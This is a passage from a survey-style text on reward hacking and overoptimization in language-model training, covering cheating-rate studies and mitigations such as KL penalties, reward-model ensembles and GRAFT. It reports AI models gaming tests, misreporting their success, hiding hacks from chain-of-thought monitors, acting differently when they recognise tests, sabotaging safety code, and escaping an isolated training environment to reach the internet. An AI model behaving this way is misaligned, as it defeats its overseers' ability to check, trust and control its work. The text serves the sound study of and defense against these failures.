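OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why successive models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI was not alarmed at first, but when mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, it traced many of them to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

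OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI calls this reward a reward signal and does not say how it was built. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it a reward model. A learned model almost certainly produced the scores, since a fixed rule could hardly recognize playfulness.

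The habit then spread in five steps:

1. The reward favored playful replies, and some of the replies it favored contained creature metaphors.
2. Reinforcement learning made those metaphors more common when the Nerdy prompt was present.
3. Mentions also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with it.
4. OpenAI reused outputs from the model as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs it is shown.
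5. Imitating those examples made the habit stronger, so new outputs contained more creatures and could supply more such examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI resorted to addressing the problem with an instruction in the prompt.

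This looks like causal Goodhart, since creature metaphors often appear in playful writing but aren't what makes it good. An error like this can also outlive the reward model that caused it. Retiring or retraining the reward model stops it from reinforcing the habit, but outputs it has already selected may remain in the data used to train later models. Developers who rely on updating a reward model therefore also have to deal with the outputs the old one selected.

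OpenAI began investigating after users complained and a safety researcher who had noticed the words asked colleagues to count them. No collapse in an evaluation score had revealed the problem. A reward model that slightly favored overconfident answers would not produce a conspicuous word to search for.

### Hacking coded tests

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, described an OpenAI reasoning model that learned during training to pass the tests for programming tasks without solving the tasks. In some environments this became its usual approach. The model often stated its plan in its chain of thought, so the researchers had a second language model read the chain of thought. This monitor caught 95% of the most common hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the reasoning model's actions.

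The monitor had worked well as a passive observer. The researchers then made it part of the reward, penalizing the policy when its chain of thought revealed a hack. This part of the study is relevant to the assumption because the monitor is an AI grader, and its approval became a proxy for honest work. Under strong optimization, the policy kept hacking but stopped revealing it in the chain of thought, so the monitor missed most cases. Its approval increased even though the policy's work did not become more honest.

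### Hacking through the environment

Many programming tasks used for training come from real software projects whose maintainers have already fixed the problem. The fix is often public, and an agent that finds the fix can use it to pass even an excellent test. The Qwen team at Alibaba ran into this while training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model for programming agents. According to Rogero, the team blocked some of the routes to existing fixes, and the agents tried others.

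The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past software problems, during training with and without a stronger blocker. Rogero takes the comparison as some evidence that successful hacks during training reinforce hacking. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, but the curves show only scores, so a rise may come from better programming or from more frequent copying. Someone has to inspect the runs to tell which.

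A far more serious failure of a training environment occurred at OpenAI in 2026. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

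A better reward model would not have prevented this, because even a perfect check of the final answer gives a stolen answer full marks. To prevent it, developers would have to either change the agents' access or make the reward depend on how the agents reached the answer. Judging how they reached it usually takes an AI grader, so the accuracy of a learned reward matters again.

### What else a policy learns from successful hacking

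A policy that is rewarded for a hack may learn other behaviors as well. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of hacking tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be hacked. Throughout the run, they measured six kinds of misbehavior that the training did not reward.

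All six kinds of misbehavior became more common around when the model began hacking successfully in more than 2% of attempts. Misbehavior did not increase when the researchers penalized hacking in a comparison run on the same environments. The documents alone did not increase it either. The misbehavior included deception, and when the final model worked on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. The setup made hacking much easier to learn than it normally is, so the experiment shows what hacking can lead to, but not how often that happens in practice.

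The researchers next applied ordinary RLHF. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the RLHF data but still misbehaved on more complex tasks, so the learned reward improved the policy only where the reward had data. A developer who tested the model only in conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior and concluded that the training had worked.

Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions state that hacking is acceptable, worked better. The model still hacked almost every time, but the spread to other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. What a policy learns from a hack apparently depends on whether the hack breaks a rule. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that nobody fully understands why it works.

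### How often current models cheat

Outsiders rarely see training runs, so most published figures describe how finished models behave in evaluations. These figures do not separate the causes described above, and most concern tests and environments rather than learned rewards.

In June 2026 the evaluation group METR tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an upper limit of 11,400, when it discarded them. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

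The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or breaks its rules. An AI monitor searched the record of each run for attempts, successful or not. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, lists the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. AISI regards all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

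On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. An agent asked to free up storage, for instance, counted as cheating when it deleted a file that another team was still using. The table shows selected results from the tracker and from Faisal's report.

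| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range is very wide, and the uncertainty is too small to explain it. But the uncertainty does make the order near the top unclear, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

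### Why the rates conflict

Gray Swan's rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are identical, but the two models differed on another benchmark, which is still under development. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, according to *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026).

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found only four cases on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. But NIST counted tasks that models solved with an answer from the internet, and most of its models were older. AISI also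 counts failed attempts, which raises its rate, but divides by all runs rather than only successful ones, which lowers it.

Instructions also affect cheating, but not reliably. When Kouremetis used the strictest of three prompts, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But for four of the models, a stricter prompt increased cheating. Some of those increases may be noise, because each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so one extra case changes a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended.

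Studies also disagree about whether more capable models hack more. In Rogero's summary, the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same general trend, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable models hack less, and AISI found no clear trend. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the written task, so even a highly capable model cannot pass honestly. On solvable tasks, a more capable model is better able to earn the reward honestly, so it has less to gain from hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts and found that models that behaved well on the standard versions might hack on harder ones.

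The other agents an agent works with can affect whether it cheats even more than the task does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any work by others, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of the agents with that experience cheated again, compared with 32% of those without it. A cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's rate in a large team.

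Every figure also depends on the detector. Efroni (2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This avoids relying on a learned judge, but it measures only the use of planted exploits, which may be easier to recognize as bait.

### Better rewards, better training or better-hidden hacking

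A rate as low as 0.8% has several possible explanations. Developers may have fixed the tests and environments used in training so that hacking is no longer rewarded. They may have trained models not to hack even when it would be rewarded. Or the models may still hack, but in situations the evaluation doesn't cover.

The argument that better rewards reduce hacking rests mostly on how training works. Training does not reinforce a hack that is never rewarded, and in MacDiarmid and colleagues' comparison run, a penalty was enough to prevent the wider misbehavior. Rogero reports broad agreement that hardening tests and environments reduces hacking. Thaman found higher hacking rates among models with more reinforcement learning after pretraining, which suggests that current rewards still teach some hacking. Developers publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to know how much better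 rewards contribute to a low hacking rate.

There is more direct evidence that training matters. AISI found that cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability and inferred that it depends largely on developers' training techniques, including alignment training. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly, though they can train on similar scenarios. OpenAI is cautious about such results. It revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

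There is some evidence of hidden hacking. In one of peralice's environments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. If Fable 5.2 also recognizes tests without being told, its measured rates will understate how often it cheats outside them. However, the sentence might instead work as a reminder to follow the rules, like Kouremetis's stricter prompts. peralice calls the results very tentative.

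The cheating was also sometimes hard to recognize. Fable 5.2 scored close to zero in most of peralice's environments, and the few runs that the grader flagged seemed at first to be false alarms, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions in ways that hid a real difference. Self-reports were of little help to AISI too. Its models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their chains of thought.

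In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high score for test recognition shaping its choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without saying so.

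METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's conspicuous cheating, partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR would worry more that they had learned to evade detection. This concern also bears on learned rewards, because a developer who keeps changing the training until an AI monitor flags fewer runs is optimizing against that monitor, even if its score never enters the reward. This selection is much weaker than the training that Baker and colleagues studied, but it favors undetected hacking just as it favors honest work.

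Studying records of ordinary use avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, but some misbehavior can still go undetected. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. In about 2% of them, agents seriously misrepresented their success, for example by deleting a test they had failed to convert and then reporting that the whole set had been converted. Serious attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. These counts exclude milder cases and predate the models at the top of Gray Swan's table.

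## Limiting optimization and combining reward models

Collecting new judgments is slow and expensive, so developers often try to make better use of their existing reward models. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, combine several reward models, lower the reward for unfamiliar outputs, or remove what the policy learned from detected hacks after training. Most of these methods reduce overoptimization in experiments, but few can correct an error that every available evaluator makes.

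### What a KL penalty does

The usual way to limit optimization is to maximize the average proxy reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a smaller τ allows stronger optimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that choosing τ is equivalent to choosing a maximum KL divergence, provided training finds the best policy. Under the same condition, training on the proxy instead of the gold reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e^(error/τ), where the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. If the reward model overrates an output by 1 point, this factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

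Suppose a starting policy has 100 equally likely replies to a prompt. Fifty are poor, with proxy and gold rewards of 0. Forty-nine are good, with proxy and gold rewards of 1. The last reply is bad, with a gold reward of −1, but the reward model gives it a proxy reward of 3.

| Penalty strength τ | Probability of the overrated reply | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1% | 0.48 |
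| 2 | 3% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 98% | −0.97 |

The good replies gain more than the overrated one when the penalty is strong, but the policy produces mostly the overrated reply when the penalty is weak. As the penalty weakens, the relative weight on overrated outputs grows exponentially, while the loss levels off once the policy produces little else. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing exponentially, which is not strictly accurate.

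The reward model ranks the bad reply first in every row. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls KL regularization a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from an inaccurate reward model without making the model more accurate.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Because of this wider gap, they left the penalty out of their other experiments. The penalty also made the gold reward level off sooner, an effect they likened to early stopping. They caution that these results could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages large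 moves away from a recent version of the policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

Later studies often compare finished policies, and in these comparisons a KL penalty can help a great deal. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a policy that stays near its starting point never reaches the stage where quality collapses. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization of a single reward model, and that penalty significantly lowered the final gold reward.

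Other evidence suggests that overoptimization depends on how a policy changes as well as how much. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested a method that lets the policy move freely among outputs like those in the reward model's training data but discourages other outputs. Policies trained this way avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary penalty had already deteriorated.

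Reinforcement learning also gains less reward than it could at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward a policy could achieve at each divergence, then compared several methods on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. A policy can therefore move a long way without gaining much reward. The researchers measured only the reward that the methods were optimizing, so the comparison does not show which method does least harm when that reward is wrong.

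According to Lambert's textbook, the KL penalty remains the most popular way to limit optimization in RLHF in 2026. It is less common with verifiable rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that recent projects have dropped the penalty when training on rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. They warn that dropping it when training with reward models or AI graders risks reward hacking.

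A newer variant, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, applies the penalty only to the prompt. A language model assigns probabilities to the words of the prompt as well as to those of its reply, and the method penalizes changes in the prompt's probabilities during training. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. The paper's proposed explanation is that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task. Three tasks are too few to tell whether the method also works against subtler errors in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers.

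### Choosing a stopping point

The simplest way to choose a stopping point is to collect some gold judgments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the n at which best-of-n sampling starts to do harm, but the equation it solves includes the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula also lets a developer make the calculation in the table above before any training, by sampling replies from the starting policy, getting a gold score for each, and averaging those scores with weights proportional to e^(proxy reward/τ).

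This estimate needs gold scores only for the starting policy's outputs, but it is least reliable under strong optimization, when the risk is greatest. It converges slowly when τ is small because a few high-scoring outputs dominate the average. The sample may also miss a rare flaw in the reward model, and the forecast will then be too optimistic.

Other methods use a substitute signal to decide when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for ending RLHF jobs on a shared computing platform. Its own rule is based on scores from an outside evaluation. Of the jobs this rule stopped, 98.3% involved reward hacking, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs. Stopping jobs when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3% of the hacking jobs but also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. Stopping every job at a fixed point saved the most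 computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy jobs.

EvalStop uses an outside evaluation in place of a gold reward, so the rule would miss problems the evaluation does not measure, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the reward model's internal representation of responses to detect over-optimization. They train the model to compress each response into a representation that keeps only the information that predicts preferences. Responses from the starting policy form a cluster in this representation. The method measures how far each new response is from the cluster's center, adjusting for the cluster's shape, and flags it if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be that far away, assuming a normal distribution. The share of flagged responses should therefore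 start near 1%, and a developer can stop training when it rises.

Hacked responses were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses, so the test may have missed hacks that GPT-4 did not recognize. Checking for outliers could also flag unusually good responses and miss mild flattery that stays close to typical responses. The self-internalization gap gives a similar warning for rubric-based training, but neither signal can show that the preferences or rubrics themselves are wrong.

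Ackermann and colleagues use the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as the policy's weights change. In one run, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics from an AI grader with 1.5 billion. The gradient grew just as the policy began to hack the grader and its true reward collapsed. The researchers think that hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a superficial change such as different formatting greatly alters the score. They therefore maximize

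average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term steers the policy toward flatter regions, and comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights makes it cheap to estimate. It beat a KL penalty in RLHF, as judged by GPT, and prevented the policy from hacking the AI grader in the mathematics task.

The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete words. It also doesn't rule out regions where the reward is flat but wrong. For example, a reward model that adds the same small bonus for every extra paragraph has no sharp peak to avoid.

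### How ensembles combine scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If their errors differ, a policy that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine k scores:

- **Mean:** the sum of the scores divided by k.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores.
- **Uncertainty-penalized:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

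In the following example, answer A has a true quality of 2, answer B has a true quality of 1, and λ is 0.5.

| Errors | Answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Independent | B | 5.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shared | A | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Shared | B | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

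When only one reward model overrates B, the worst-case and uncertainty-penalized scores correctly rank A higher, but the error is so large that the mean still ranks B higher. When all three models overrate B by about 2 points, every method chooses B, and the models' close agreement makes this wrong choice look safe.

Combining scores this way requires the reward models to share a common zero point. Training depends only on differences in score, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another does. The lowest score would then always come from the same model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solve this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

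### The first experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and used the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one condition, they randomly reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

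In best-of-n experiments up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-penalized score showed no overoptimization, but optimizing its mean score did when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, so a developer using an ensemble can let the policy move further before restraining it.

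Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human-labeled data. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also affects which texts the model sees. For each task, they then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 outputs more than half the time.

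Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining. In best-of-n on a summarization task, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. An ensemble of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Judging with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, revealed more overoptimization, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

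All members of the ensemble shared some errors. A policy trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of its replies, compared with roughly 8% of replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

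Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a matching result. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean reward approaches the policy that training on the average reward across all possible members would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. The members' errors cancel if that average equals the gold reward, but if the average is biased, adding members makes the policy follow the bias more closely.

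### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connected this problem to the strength of optimization. Suppose J evaluators have errors of equal variance, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Their mean score is then as noisy as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.7 independent ones and 100 are worth just under 2. No number of additional evaluators would bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

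Disagreement between evaluators gives little indication of how much error remains after averaging, because it measures the errors on which they differ, and averaging tends to cancel those. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot identify an error all the evaluators share. For example, if every evaluator gives long answers an undeserved extra point, the scores are the same as if long answers were a point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality, or an assumption that stands in for it.

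They also prove a guarantee for best-of-n. If the errors have light tails, the selected answer falls short of the best available one by an average of at most

2√(2v ln n),

where v bounds the spread of the mean error and equals its variance if the errors are normal. The guarantee quantifies the benefit of diverse evaluators, since a lower correlation reduces v. But it is very loose. For five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 and errors of variance 1, v is 0.6, and the bound at n = 32 is 4.1. If quality also has a variance of 1, the best of 32 answers is only about 2.1 above average, so choosing at random would satisfy the guarantee. In Afrin and Shihab's own simulations, the average shortfall never exceeded 12% of the bound.

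The guarantee extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved after each step. Reinforcement learning tends to violate this condition because it moves the policy toward outputs that score too highly. Checking the condition takes a lot of data even for best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the error with 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, and the result was uninformative in all 855 cases. They estimate that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 pairs.

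Their experiment with five evaluators shows a modest practical benefit. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, only about 3% of them correct. On 120 test problems, the mean of the five scores selected a correct answer 10% of the time. For another 27% of the problems, the ensemble selected a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Five evaluators beat single ones by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Neither worst-case scoring nor an uncertainty penalty clearly improved on the mean, in contrast to Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels. However, with so few correct answers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

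### Correlated errors between language models

Graders can make the same errors even when they are AI models from different families rather than reward models that differ only in random seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items with known labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

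A majority vote cannot correct an item that all nine judges get wrong, and optimization could make such items more common. For example, in the experiments with reasoning graders, responses that misled the training grader also misled GPT-4.1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. Replacing weak graders with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for an ensemble to catch. Part of the correlation could arise because accurate models, when wrong, choose answers that are closer to the truth.

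### Pessimism, constraints and weight averaging

Pessimistic methods treat uncertain scores as too high. Worst-case scoring is a simple example, but a single reward model can also be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer overestimates unfamiliar responses. Policies trained against the resulting model did better without a KL penalty, while those trained against an ordinary reward model did better with one. The penalty apparently limited the policy's improvement once the reward model was pessimistic enough.

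*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n by lowering the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. Quality kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it improved and then declined. It is difficult to decide how cautious to be, because excellent responses can also be unfamiliar. The method also offers little protection against flattery, which is familiar and which human raters often reward.

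Another option is soft best-of-n, which relies less on the top score by choosing among the n outputs at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidate robot actions at a time, using separate scores for safety and task success. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

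Constrained optimization is useful when the reward has several components. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) limit each component's score to the point beyond which a higher score no longer indicates better quality. If a chatbot's reward combines relevance and length, for instance, training stops rewarding additional length once the average length score reaches its limit, but continues to reward relevance. In their dialogue experiments, this method scored higher on the final evaluation than fixed weights did. However, finding the limits requires some access to that evaluation.

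Weight averaging merges several reward models into one by averaging their weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one, and Ramé and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained against it usually beat policies trained against a single reward model. But the reward models must share the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that weight averaging therefore does not address errors that come from pretraining, and they found that diversity in pretraining was the most valuable kind.

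### Removing what the policy learns from detected hacks

If a monitor can recognize some hacks, the obvious response is to penalize them. As Baker and colleagues' experiment with chains of thought showed, this can teach the policy to evade the monitor. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method called GRAFT that leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two groups of new neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Training then works as follows:

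1. The policy attempts tasks with both adapters active, and the monitor checks each attempt.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it. Otherwise, both adapters learn.
3. In separate practice, usually on similar tasks that offer no opportunity to hack, the policy uses and trains only the retain adapter.
4. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

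Because a flagged attempt keeps its full reward, the policy gains nothing by hiding a hack.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to combine given numbers into a target value. The model returned both a solution and the test for that solution, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passed, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor recognized only the tests that always passed. A penalty eliminated those tests, but the model then removed the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of its attempts, while the monitor detected no hacking.

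With GRAFT, the model cheated with always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The undetected hacks never became common, probably because the policy was already earning full reward from the easy hack.

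GRAFT also worked in six toy environments with a model of 135 million parameters. In one of them, the reward included a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". Training with a penalty led the model to use "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT reduced both the detected and the undetected words. The GRAFT runs did use a penalty when training the retain adapter alone, because the researchers had trouble designing suitable hack-free tasks. When they didn't train the retain adapter separately, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments.

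In a larger test, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate programming sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labeled only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to hack, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained to imitate only honest sessions hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and the results did not clearly favor GRAFT. The test used supervised fine-tuning with one run per method, so it provides little evidence about large-scale reinforcement learning.

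GRAFT can fail if the policy hacks so consistently that it never practices the intended solution. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Undetected hacks may survive if they have little in common with the detected ones. The announcement, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. The researchers deliberately chose cases where penalties fail, and none of their reinforcement learning runs used an AI grader as the monitor. GRAFT could in principle also help with a learned reward model, but someone would first have to identify some of the outputs that the reward model overrates.

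## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as optimization moves the policy away from the model's training data. The obvious remedy is to collect judgments of the new outputs and train the reward model again:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy.
2. Ask people, or a more trusted model, to compare them.
3. Retrain the reward model, usually on the old and new comparisons together.
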